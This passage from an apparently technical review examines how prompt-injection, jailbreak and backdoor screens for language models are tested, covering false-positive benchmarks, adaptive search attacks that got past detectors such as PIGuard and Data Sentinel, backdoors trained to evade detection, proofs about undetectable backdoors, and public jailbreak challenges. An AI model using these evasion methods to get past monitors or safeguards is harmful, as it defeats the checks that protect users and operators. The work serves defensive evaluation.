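where R_b is the word's rank among the harmless prompts and R_m its rank among the attacks. Suppose "ignore" is the 20th most common word in the attacks and the 2,000th in the harmless prompts. The difference is 1,980, which makes it a strong candidate. After removing unsuitable words, they had an LLM write harmless prompts around the rest. The set has 339 prompts, each with one, two or three of the words. *CAPTURE* (2025) used the same words in harmless prompts tied to particular uses, such as questions about films or shares, because a phrase that looks odd in one application may be routine in another.

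Some recent screens do well on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 flagged none of the prompts with one or two trigger words and 0.9% of those with three. Another screen, Granite, flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. But these screens mainly look for harmful content, so they are less likely than an injection detector to react to the word "ignore". A screen that never flags anything would also get a perfect score on NotInject, so the result should be reported with a detection rate.

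Raising the threshold may not prevent false alarms. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, found that harmless prompts with security vocabulary often got injection scores close to certainty. Any threshold above those scores would also let many real attacks through.

The wording of an LLM judge's instructions can have the same effect. Fomin tried four versions with Llama 3.1 8B. The version that told the judge to act as a security analyst caught 93% of hidden injections, while the plainest caught 11%. But the security analyst version also flagged 41% of harmless prompts from one instruction dataset and 91% of harmless emails.

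Real users' prompts can raise a screen's false positive rate even when nobody has chosen them to be difficult. As described earlier, Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to allow 5% false positives on curated instructions and got far more on ToxicChat. The result was similar on WildChat, a second set of real users' prompts, where the false positive rate was 20.0% on Llama 2. A much simpler classifier, trained on MTK's stored examples, flagged 19.8% of harmless ToxicChat prompts. So the problem occurs with more than one method and more than one set of prompts.

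### Misses that a new threshold cannot fix

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) comes closest to the procedure at the start of this section. It set a threshold for each of three detectors, ProtectAI v2 and the two sizes of Prompt Guard 2, to allow 1% false positives on a set of direct prompts. Without changing the thresholds, it then tested the detectors on jailbreaks, on injections hidden in documents, and on NotInject. The share of attacks they missed ranged from 1% to 97%.

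Biswas also measured how sure the detectors were when they missed. If p is the attack probability that a detector gives to a prompt, the severity is

S = average of (1 − p) over the missed attacks

Severity (S) was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every detector and every type of attack, so the typical missed attack scored very close to zero, and lowering the threshold a little would not catch it. S needs careful interpretation, though, because a missed attack always scores below the threshold, so S has to be near 1 if the threshold is already very low.

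Calibration error, a common check on a detector's probabilities, can hide this. It measures how far the probabilities are from the actual share of attacks among prompts with similar scores. For one of the Prompt Guard 2 models on injected scams and misinformation, the error was 0.06 over all prompts, which would normally pass, but 0.91 over the attacks alone. The attacks had little effect on the overall error because they made up only 7% of the set, with 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents. Even if the detector had given every attack a probability of zero, the attacks could not have added more than 0.07 to the overall error.

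### Language and length

There is little good evidence on how well screens work in a new language. Fomin's classifier on Llama 3.1 8B caught 56% of the attacks in a multilingual dataset that it had not been trained on. This is low, but the dataset differed from the others in more than language. Akhi's test had only eight attacks and eight harmless prompts in other languages, which is too few to support a conclusion. A proper test would run a screen on the same attacks and harmless prompts before and after translation, and compare the results.

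Longer prompts are a practical problem for small classifiers. Biswas cut every input off at 512 tokens but placed the injected instruction at the end of the document, so the detector would never have received the attack in any document longer than that. An operator who used the detector in the same way would miss the attack too, but the miss would not show whether the detector could recognise the instruction.

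Fomin avoided this with Prompt Guard 2 by splitting long inputs into pieces of 512 tokens and keeping the highest score. However, each additional piece is another chance for a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of pieces and the errors are independent, it will flag almost 10% of harmless documents that have ten pieces. A threshold set on short prompts would therefore be too low for long ones.

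### A new target model

A text-only screen such as ONION performs the same regardless of the target model. In tests by Yi and colleagues, its results were identical for Llama, Mistral and GPT-3.5. However, its results varied with the prompts used. With the same trigger word, ONION's AUROC was 0.67 when the harmful requests came from AdvBench and 0.43 when they came from another set.

If a screen uses the target model, its score may not carry over to a different target model. UniGuardian's jailbreak scores were similar on models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, but that seems unusual. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, STRIP's AUROC with the logo trigger was 0.89 on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, but 0.51 on the 3-billion version and 0.50 on the 32-billion version.

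Fomin had to train a new classifier for each target model, because each has its own hidden states. Training left out InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in the results of tool calls. The classifier for Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of those attacks, while the one for Qwen 3.5 2B, trained by the same method, caught none. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figure was 29% or 65%, depending on which layer the classifier read. An operator who upgrades the target model should treat such a screen as untested.

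### Hijacked reasoning in multimodal models

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed InertiaGuard for multimodal models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The backdoor it targets makes the model change its conclusion partway through, in words that resemble genuine self-correction. InertiaGuard monitors this written reasoning, so it is not purely an input screen.

It compares how much the model changes its mind with how uncertain it was while writing. At the end of each sentence, the detector asks the model for its current answer and records the probability of each option. For a stretch of reasoning from point i to point j, it calculates

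belief inertia = H − D_KL(pⱼ ‖ pᵢ)

H is the total entropy of the model's next-word predictions over the stretch, so it is high when the model could easily have written something else. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the answer probabilities moved.

Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 90% and a wrong one 10%, and after two more sentences those probabilities are 1% and 99%. The divergence is about 2.2. If H was 6, because several possibilities were open to the model, the belief inertia is 3.8. If the model wrote the two sentences almost automatically and H was only 0.5, the belief inertia is a suspicious −1.7. InertiaGuard takes the lowest value over all stretches in which at least one word depends strongly on the image, and raises an alarm if that value is below a threshold.

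The backdoors came from training on two sets of questions. On new prompts from those sets, InertiaGuard's average AUROC was 0.993, and it caught 97% of hijacks at a target of 5% false positives. On two other sets, the figures were 0.979 and 90%. The scores of the baseline vision-language model that judged the reasoning dropped much further. Averaged over the published results for each pair of sets, its AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.92 and its detection rate from 91% to 35%.

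InertiaGuard also achieved AUROCs of at least 0.96 with other triggers and on larger and newer models. Zhang and colleagues reset the threshold for every model and dataset, using 50 harmless examples each time. The results therefore show that the signal carries over, but not whether a fixed threshold would. With 50 examples, a 5% threshold depends on the two or three most extreme ones.

### A test design that measures the loss

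These results support a stricter test than a random split:

1. **Hold out whole families of attack.** Leaving out one dataset is not enough if a similar one remains. When Fomin left out only AdvBench or only HarmBench, accuracy on their harmful requests was 71%. With both left out, it was 45%.
2. **Hold out whole sources, harmless ones included.** Each format in the test should contain both attacks and harmless prompts, so that recognising an email or an encoded string doesn't give away the answer.
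3. **Set one threshold and freeze it.** The tester sets it on harmless prompts from the original setting and carries it to every new one.
4. **Report both rates for each new setting.** An average over all settings can hide a family of attacks that the screen misses completely.
5. **Then reset the threshold on the new harmless traffic and report both rates again.** This separates a badly placed threshold from a signal that has become weaker.

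MTK's results on Llama 2, given earlier, show why the last two steps matter. Detection looked excellent with the threshold from curated prompts, but fell sharply once the threshold was set to suit real users.

Holding out every source in turn means training the screen many times. This takes minutes for Fomin's simple classifiers but could take a great deal of computation for a guard model with billions of parameters. An outsider also cannot do this with a released detector whose training data is secret. The best substitute is probably to write new attacks and harmless prompts after the detector's release, since those cannot have been in its training data.

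## What happens when the attacker adapts to the screen?

Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows how a defence works. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Most input screens have nothing like a key, so a test in this tradition needs an attacker who knows how the screen works and adapts to it.

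In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner applied this standard to ten published detectors of adversarial images, which are pictures that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. They got past all ten detectors. Such a detector is often a neural network itself, so an attacker who can fool the classifier can usually fool the detector at the same time.

### Why a static score depends on the attacks

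A static test averages results over existing prompts, but an adaptive attacker needs only one prompt that scores below the threshold and works on the target model, and can write new prompts to find it. A screen could catch 99% of a benchmark and still be easy to get past if an attacker can copy what worked in the other 1%.

Repeated attempts help even an attacker who learns nothing from them. If each new prompt has an independent 5% chance of passing the screen and working, the attacker has a better than even chance of at least one success after 14 attempts and a 90% chance after 45.

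The perplexity filters of 2023 are a simple example. GCG appeared that year, and flagging its gibberish suffixes was an obvious response. This can work very well, and few GCG attacks succeeded against the filter that Chen and colleagues tested. But jailbreaks in general don't need gibberish. PAIR, from October 2023, and TAP, from December, both write fluent prompts, and the perplexity filter that Wang and colleagues tested caught none of the TAP prompts. An attacker could get past the filter just by switching methods, so the good score against GCG reflected the gibberish in GCG's prompts at least as much as the filter's effectiveness.

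### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. They criticise two common ways of testing defences: reusing a fixed list of old attack prompts, and running a general-purpose method such as GCG with little compute and without adjusting it to the defence.

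| Kind of defence | Defences tested | How they work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Add markers, reminders or protective text to the prompt |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Train the model on examples of attacks |
| Detectors | Protect AI, Prompt Guard, PIGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel, MELON | Run a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about |

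All their attacks follow the same loop: propose candidates, score them, and use the promising ones to write the next batch. The researchers ran this loop in four ways. The first used the model's gradients. The second used reinforcement learning, which updates the weights of an attacking LLM according to how well its attempts score. The third was an evolutionary search in which an LLM rewrites earlier attempts, and the fourth relied on people. For each defence, the team chose the approach it expected to work best, so no defence faced all four.

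They also distinguish three levels of access. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. Of the two kinds of black-box attacker, the stronger sees output scores and the weaker sees only the final text or verdict. At every level, they assume the attacker has plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computation that would take.

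### What happened to the detectors

The evolutionary search and human attackers targeted the four detectors in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an LLM agent carries out office and travel tasks while an attacker hides instructions in the material it reads. The search ran on 80 pairs of user and attacker tasks, with up to 800 queries for each pair. After every attempt, it received the detector's verdict and confidence score. An attack counted as a success only if it got past the detector and the agent carried out the hidden instruction.

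These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the target model. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with AgentDojo.

| Screen | Fixed attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
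| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard is the clearest example of how a static test can mislead. It stopped the fixed attack every time but failed against the search in 71% of cases. Prompt Guard and Model Armor are weaker examples because they barely reduced the success of the fixed attack, so a static test would already have revealed their weakness.

PIGuard's relative strength may also come partly from blocking indiscriminately. With it in place, the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. A screen that blocks legitimate emails along with malicious ones can stop attacks without recognizing them.

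With GPT-5 Mini as the target, the fixed attack never worked, even without a screen, so every screen got a perfect static score without having to stop anything. The search succeeded 75% of the time without a screen and between 49% and 81% with one. The 81% is for Protect AI, which sometimes blacked out the information the attacker wanted to steal. Nasr and colleagues left those tasks out of its results, so its figure covers a different set of tasks and doesn't show that the detector helped the attacker.

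Data Sentinel, from the secret-knowledge group, is also an input screen. It adds the incoming text to a request for an LLM to repeat a secret key. If the LLM fails to repeat the key, the screen flags the text as having taken control. Its designers trained it against an adaptive attacker and reported almost no missed attacks. The reinforcement-learning attacker nevertheless found text that redirected the target model even though the screen's LLM still repeated the key. The target model then performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

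The test of MELON gives a rough idea of how much it helps to keep a defence's design secret. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy request and raises an alarm if both runs take the same action. With Llama 3.3 70B, a search that used no knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time. The rate rose to 95% when the attacker knew the paper and the implementation. Secrecy would therefore have helped a little, but MELON failed most of the time even when the attacker knew nothing about it.

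### People against automated search

More than 500 people took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's actions as it processed their text, but nobody told them whether a defence was in place. Participants and the automated search both attempted 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of these, while at least one participant succeeded in every one.

The comparison favours the humans because it sets everyone's pooled attempts against a single run of the search. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The search was therefore about as good as a strong contestant, but not as good as all the contestants combined.

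In the contest, 23.8% of submissions targeting Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded with Prompt Guard in place, compared with 9.3% without it. The screen probably did not make the agent easier to attack. The contest rewarded the shortest successful text, so people who had found a working attack had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, which would raise the success rate. The success rate may therefore reflect these repeat submissions more than the screen's effect.

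### How far the results reach

All the detector tests used prompt injection, so their results may not apply equally to jailbreaks. A hidden instruction to send an email can look like routine office text, whereas a request for help with a weapon usually has to mention the weapon in some form, which gives a harm classifier more evidence to detect. The tests also involved no backdoors, and unlike UniGuardian and BEAT, none of the four detectors measures how the target model reacts to a prompt.

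The attacker could also see the detector's confidence score, whereas a real service may return only a refusal, or no explanation at all. But anyone can download an open detector such as Prompt Guard and read its scores, so hiding the score offers little protection unless the operator also hides which detector it uses.

Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing the figures across defences, because the benchmarks and attacks differ. A 90% success rate means that the search eventually found an attack that worked on 90% of the tasks. The screen may have blocked dozens of attempts along the way, so the figure does not imply a 10% detection rate.

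Some later studies test jailbreaks and newer screens. *SelfGrader* (2026) introduces a jailbreak detector of the same name and reruns adaptive attacks that use feedback from the guardrail. TAP got past Prompt Guard 93% of the time, close to what Wang and colleagues found with the same attack, while SelfGrader's own results stayed stable. *WARD* (2026) describes a screen for web agents that its designers trained against an adaptive attacker, and reports near-perfect detection of text written to fool the screen. Both results are encouraging, but the screens' designers ran the tests, and Data Sentinel also did well until other people attacked it.

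The size of the gap between static and adaptive results is uncertain. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the strongest static attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average with a small Qwen model, while the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. However, the static figure covers 420 cases and the adaptive figure covers only 40, which the researchers describe as a vulnerable subset, so part of the increase could come from testing on cases that were easier to attack.

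### Why a breakable screen may still be useful

Defenders can reply that most attackers are not this determined. Nasr and colleagues largely agree, writing that detectors can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks and are "a useful—but limited—component of a broader defense strategy."

Attacks also take more queries when a screen is in place. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number before the first success rose from 13 without a screen to between 21 and 46 with one. These medians leave out tasks on which the search never succeeded, so they understate the increase. A few dozen extra queries hardly matter to an automated attacker whom nobody is watching, but they could matter a great deal if the operator notices repeated flags and suspends the account. The study did not test the effect of such suspensions.

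This also explains how the results fit with Xin and colleagues' finding that at least one filter catches nearly every published jailbreak method, which came from a static test. A screen can catch most prompts that people copy from the internet and still fail against someone who spends an afternoon trying to get past it. If that person then publishes a working prompt, others can copy it, and the screen also does worse against unskilled attackers until the operator updates it.

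An operator therefore has to decide which attackers the screen needs to stop. For a shop's chatbot, stopping copied prompts may be enough. If a single successful attack could do serious harm, the operator needs to see how the screen holds up against attackers who have time and a reason to succeed. Anthropic invited outsiders to attack its Constitutional Classifiers for this reason.

Sometimes checking the model's output with ordinary program code is more reliable than building a better detector. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from LLMs under nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only program code that checked each answer before it reached the user succeeded, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This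 works for secrets because the operator knows exactly what must not appear in the answer, but nobody can list every harmful answer.

### How much do extra rounds help?

*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at ICML 2026, measures how attack success grows with the number of attempts. The defenders are LLMs with no separate input screen. In each of 21 scenarios, an attacking LLM has up to 15 rounds and can read the defender's earlier replies, but the defender treats every message as a new conversation.

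In 945 contests between three attacking models and three defending models, 0% to 1% of attacks succeeded on the first turn, but 8.3% to 19.0% succeeded within 15 rounds, depending on the defender. A test that stopped after one message would have made all three defenders look almost perfect.

It is harder to tell how much of the increase comes from adaptation. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who learned nothing would still succeed at least once in 15 attempts 14% of the time. But if the early successes all came from a few easy scenarios, repetition alone would help less, and learning would explain more of the increase. A comparison with 15 unrelated attempts would separate the effect of learning from that of repetition. The distinction may not matter much to an operator, since real attackers can also retry.

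In these contests, a low average also hid a serious weakness. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall rate, 8.3%, but in one scenario attackers beat it 60% of the time, compared with 7% for each of the other two defenders. With about 15 contests per defender in each scenario, that is roughly nine losses for Claude and one for each of the others. The choice of attacker also matters, since the three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone.

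### Backdoor attackers have to adapt in advance

A backdoor attacker has to choose the trigger before releasing the model. But an attacker who trains the model can download published screens, test the backdoor against them privately and keep adjusting the training until the trigger no longer stands out. An adaptive backdoor test should therefore retrain the backdoor against the screen, not just reword the prompts afterwards.

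Hu, Ding and colleagues, in *DUP*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference, ran a limited test of this kind. DUP first flags suspicious inputs and then uses them to train the backdoor out of the model. Its detector reads the model's internal features and combines two measurements. One is the Mahalanobis distance,

M(x) = √((f(x) − c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − c))

where f(x) is the list of features for input x at one layer, c is their average over clean inputs, and Σ describes how clean features normally vary. A large distance means that the input is unusual even after allowing for that variation. The other measurement looks at how the features change from layer to layer, and rises if most of the change runs in a single direction. In ordinary tests with four kinds of trigger, four models and three datasets, the detector had an average AUROC of 0.981.

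The adaptive test added a penalty to the attacker's training that pulled the features of triggered texts towards those of clean ones. It covered only BERT, on the film reviews in SST-2. The table shows how often the trigger still worked after DUP had cleaned the model.

| Trigger | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor trained to blend in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rare word | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| Fixed sentence | 0.2% | 0% |
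| Writing style | 5.8% | 12.3% |
| Sentence structure | 5.5% | 8.4% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that DUP is robust to adaptive attacks, but they don't report how many triggered inputs the detector caught once the attacker had adapted. That is the most important number for an input screen, and cleaning may succeed even if the detector finds only some of the triggered inputs. They also don't report how well the adapted triggers worked before cleaning, and a penalty that weakened the backdoor would make DUP look better.

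The penalty targeted only the distance. The researchers suggest that the layer-to-layer measurement kept the detector working, but an attacker who had read the paper would try to suppress that measurement too. The layer-to-layer measurement may also be too weak to work alone. In the ordinary tests on BERT, adding it to the distance raised the AUROC by at most about 0.01.

Liu and Zou's test of Groundedness Drift, described earlier, was more demanding because they trained the backdoored model against the signal their screen uses and reported the screen's own score.

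### What the proofs say about filtering prompts

Adaptive tests can show that a particular screen fails, but not that every possible screen must fail. Several theoretical results address whether every screen must fail, but they depend heavily on their assumptions.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, prove that for some models no prompt filter much faster than the model can work. They assume that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that a sender can create quickly but that take a long series of steps to solve, and using more computers doesn't help. A standard version asks for

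r^(2ᵗ) mod n

which means squaring r t times and keeping only the remainder after division by n, a product of two primes. Anyone who knows the primes has a shortcut. Take n = 77 = 7 × 11, r = 2 and t = 10. Without the primes, the solver has to square ten times. With them, the sender divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, keeps the remainder 4, and gets the answer 2⁴ = 16. In a real puzzle, n is hundreds of digits long and t is enormous, but the shortcut stays short.

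In the proof, a puzzle conceals a harmful instruction inside a prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but the filter does not, so it cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one. In lecture notes from MIT (2026), the model runs for t steps and the filter for t^ε, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If the model takes a trillion steps, the filter gets a million when ε is 0.5 and about 63 billion when ε is 0.9.

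The theorem rules out a fast filter that is guaranteed to work for every model. It can't be used to predict how often Llama Guard will fail in front of a particular chatbot. The model in the proof searches each prompt for a hidden puzzle, and developers do not deliberately build chatbots to do that. The theorem also doesn't cover screens that use as much computation as the target model, such as those that run the target model on the prompt.

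An earlier version, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), contains two results that are closer to a backdoor. In one, the model and the attacker share a secret key. In the other, the attacker uses a public key whose secret counterpart is inside the model. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, even a filter that runs longer than the model cannot recognise the harmful prompts in either case, as long as its running time stays within practical bounds (polynomial time). But the filter in these results doesn't have the secret key, and the results do not rule out that a defender who can inspect the weights could find it.

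Both versions also prove that checking the output can fail when harm is hard to recognise in the answer. An output filter is simple to build for harm that is easy to recognise, such as a leaked password.

### What the proofs say about backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, study whether a customer can tell a tampered classifier from a clean one, which is a different task from screening prompts. Their first construction uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The backdoor activates only on inputs that carry a valid signature. The construction works for any classifier, and a customer who can only query the classifier has no practical way to find a single input on which it behaves differently from the clean version.

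They also construct backdoors that stay hidden from someone who can read all the weights and training data. The attacker runs the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. This stronger result applies only to particular kinds of simple network, a restriction that *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) also stresses. Neither result shows that a screen must miss a triggered prompt.

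Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study that problem in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). In their setting, the defender has the model's full description and one input, and must decide whether that input is a trigger. The defender runs the model on random inputs, learns its normal behaviour from the answers, and predicts its answer to the given input. If the real answer differs, the input may be a trigger. This works because a backdoor changes very few answers. If it affects one input in 10,000, a random sample of 100 will contain no affected inputs 99% of the time, so the defender usually learns the clean behaviour. Repeating the process with new samples and taking a majority vote makes the result more reliable.

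They prove that such a defence is practical whenever the type of function is efficiently learnable, meaning an algorithm can learn it from examples in reasonable time. For general circuits of moderate size, which can perform almost any practical computation, they prove that no efficient defence works in every case, again under cryptographic assumptions. LLMs are closer to general circuits than to the simple functions for which the defence works. The positive results also assume that the trigger is chosen at random, whereas real attackers choose their own.

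Whether a defender can learn a backdoor's trigger rule can depend on how the attacker plants the backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who influence the model only through the labels of poisoned training examples, which record whether each example should activate the backdoor. If training can teach the model a trigger rule from those examples, a defender can learn the rule by running the same training on an equal number of labelled examples. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn in this way.

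Kaneko tested this on four LLMs with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With the sentence-structure trigger from *Hidden Killer*, the backdoored models distinguished triggered from untriggered inputs with 86% accuracy, and the defender's reconstruction reached 84%. With a secret rule designed to be hard to learn, both stayed close to chance (50%).

This is good news for defenders, but it assumes they already have labelled examples of the trigger. These tests used 10,000 triggered examples, while an operator facing an unknown backdoor starts with none. Kaneko shows that an existing tool can sometimes produce suitable examples from the model itself. For triggers that require several strings to appear together, this worked with up to eight strings, but with ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy. The result also doesn't apply to an attacker who writes the backdoor directly into the weights.

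It may be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. Suppose a program adds numbers correctly except on a few inputs chosen by an attacker. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. None of these inputs is likely to be one the attacker chose. If the program is right on 85% of random inputs, all three answers are right about 61% of the time, so repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common result gives the correct sum.

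The method depends on a known relationship between the answers to different questions. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that versions of it work for tasks in which the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, and for some simple yes-or-no functions such as shallow decision trees. Nobody has found a comparable rule for a chatbot's answers.

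## How are the safeguards of deployed models tested?

A deployed model usually has several safeguards, such as safety training, an input screen and an output filter. Outside testers typically see only whether the system gave a harmful answer, not which safeguard stopped the attacks that failed. Most of the scores below therefore measure the whole system rather than the detection rate of its input screen.

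The simplest approach is a static test. MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, sends a system 1,200 prompts in plain form, repeats the test with jailbreaks and reports the difference between the two safety scores. If safe answers fall from 95% to 75%, the difference is 20 percentage points. The difference can be smaller for a much less safe system, such as one that falls from 60% to 50%. It also doesn't measure how long an attacker would need to find a working prompt, which matters a lot when attackers adapt, as they did in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. Some testers therefore measure the attacker's effort in hours, attempts or dollars.

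### Hours

Anthropic tests its Constitutional Classifiers by measuring the hours people spend trying to get past them. The "constitution" is a list of rules about content, which might allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that the company has its Claude model write many prompts and answers that follow or break the rules, then translates some and rewrites others in the style of known jailbreaks. It trains classifiers on these examples to check both the user's input and the model's output.

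The testers look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets harmful answers to many different requests. One answer is usually of little use to someone building a weapon, who needs help with many steps. In the first test, a jailbreak counted as universal only if it produced detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to win up to $15,000, and none found a universal jailbreak.

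That system was a prototype that refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computation. Anthropic then built a more practical version. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. It increased computation by 23.7%. On 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The 3,000 hours and the 0.38-point increase come from different versions, so they don't show that a single system was both that robust and that practical.

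In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to make a protected model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got it to answer all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, because the second needed parts of the answer as input and had to be changed for some questions. Successful participants used role play, replaced harmful words with harmless ones, and used encodings to get past the output classifier.

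A 2026 successor runs a quick check on all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more compute. Suppose the quick check uses 1 unit of compute, the classifier uses 50, and 2% of exchanges need both. The average is then 2 units per exchange, instead of 50 if the classifier checked everything. The successor also judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it, and uses linear probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations.

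Anthropic reports that these changes cut the system's compute use by a factor of 40 compared with its own baseline version of the conversation classifier, not with the 2025 system. The successor refuses 0.05% of production traffic, or about 500 exchanges in a million. Because attacks are rare, as the base-rate example showed, a refusal rate this low means far fewer mistaken refusals.

| Test | Hours of attack | Questions | Universal jailbreaks |
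| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prototype | Over 3,000 | 10 | 0 |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | About 3,700 | 8 | 1, plus 1 borderline |
| 2026 successor | Over 1,700 | 8 | 0 |

For the successor, an attack counted only if all eight answers were comparable in detail to those of an unprotected model.

The two tests that found no universal jailbreaks don't show that those systems were harder to break than the one in the public challenge. If universal jailbreaks turned up at a steady rate of one per 3,700 hours, as in the challenge, the chance of finding none would be e^(−3,000/3,700), or 44%, in 3,000 hours and 63% in 1,700 hours. Finding none in 1,700 hours rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one per 570 hours.

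Total hours also depend on whose time the testers count. The 3,700 hours cover only the 339 people who got past at least one question, while all 13,960 visitors together spent an estimated 10,000 hours or more. An hour of attempts by a beginner is also a very different test from an hour by an expert. And the total doesn't show how long any one attacker needed, which for the winning team was at most a week.

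The conditions of the challenge made it somewhat easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal service it could update them and investigate users who repeatedly triggered them. Researchers have since broken Constitutional Classifiers with an automated attack, so counting human hours no longer accounts for everything an attacker could do.

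The time needed to jailbreak a model can also be used to compare models and kinds of harm. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported that jailbreaks took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, although every system eventually broke. More capable models were not reliably safer, as capability scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes the gains in resistance to engineering work on safeguards.

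Davies's 7 hours cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's 3,700 hours, because Anthropic's total includes the time of everyone who failed, and its test required detailed answers to all eight questions.

### Attempts

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, publishes a record of safety tests called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the chance that a single attempt will break a model's safeguards. The company keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. Its tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse cover 54 models and include single messages and conversations over several turns.

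As the earlier example with a 5% chance showed, small chances add up for someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 2%, the chance after 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. The first column of figures below gives two of the tracker's November 2026 results for chemical misuse, with the 2% example between them. The other columns apply the formula to these values.

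| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 13% | 76% |
| Example | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 44% | 99.7% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon differ by a factor of four in how often a single attempt produces a harmful answer. After 100 independent attempts, each model would probably have given at least one.

Real attempts are not independent, so the true chance of success over repeated attempts can be higher or lower than a calculation that assumes independence would give. Suppose attempts succeed half the time on 4% of requests and never on the rest. The average success rate is 2%, but an attacker with one particular request in mind has only about a 4% chance of success, even after 100 attempts. Repeating a prompt that the screen has already blocked may achieve nothing. But an attacker who learns from each refusal should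 do better over time, and one who finds a working technique can use it again.

Gray Swan's public contests suggest that success is concentrated among a minority of participants. In a contest that ran from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% of messages. Only 1,179 people achieved any breaks, with an average of 133 each. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, someone who sent 100 messages would have a 94% chance of at least one break. Participants sent more than 1,200 messages on average, yet 74% of them achieved no breaks. Many of them probably gave up early, but differences in skill and the reuse of successful prompts are likely to explain much of the gap.

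Break rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. Gray Swan counts every user message in the contest, so a conversation that takes ten messages to produce one harmful answer has a break rate of 10%. The rate would be 100% if the whole conversation counted as one attempt, which makes the contest's percentages hard to compare with those from tests that count this way.

A rate per attempt is still useful to an operator who limits how often people can try. If the operator suspends an account after five flagged prompts, the difference between 1.4% and 5.7% matters much more than over 100 attempts. But an attacker can get around such a limit by using many accounts or practising on a similar model elsewhere.

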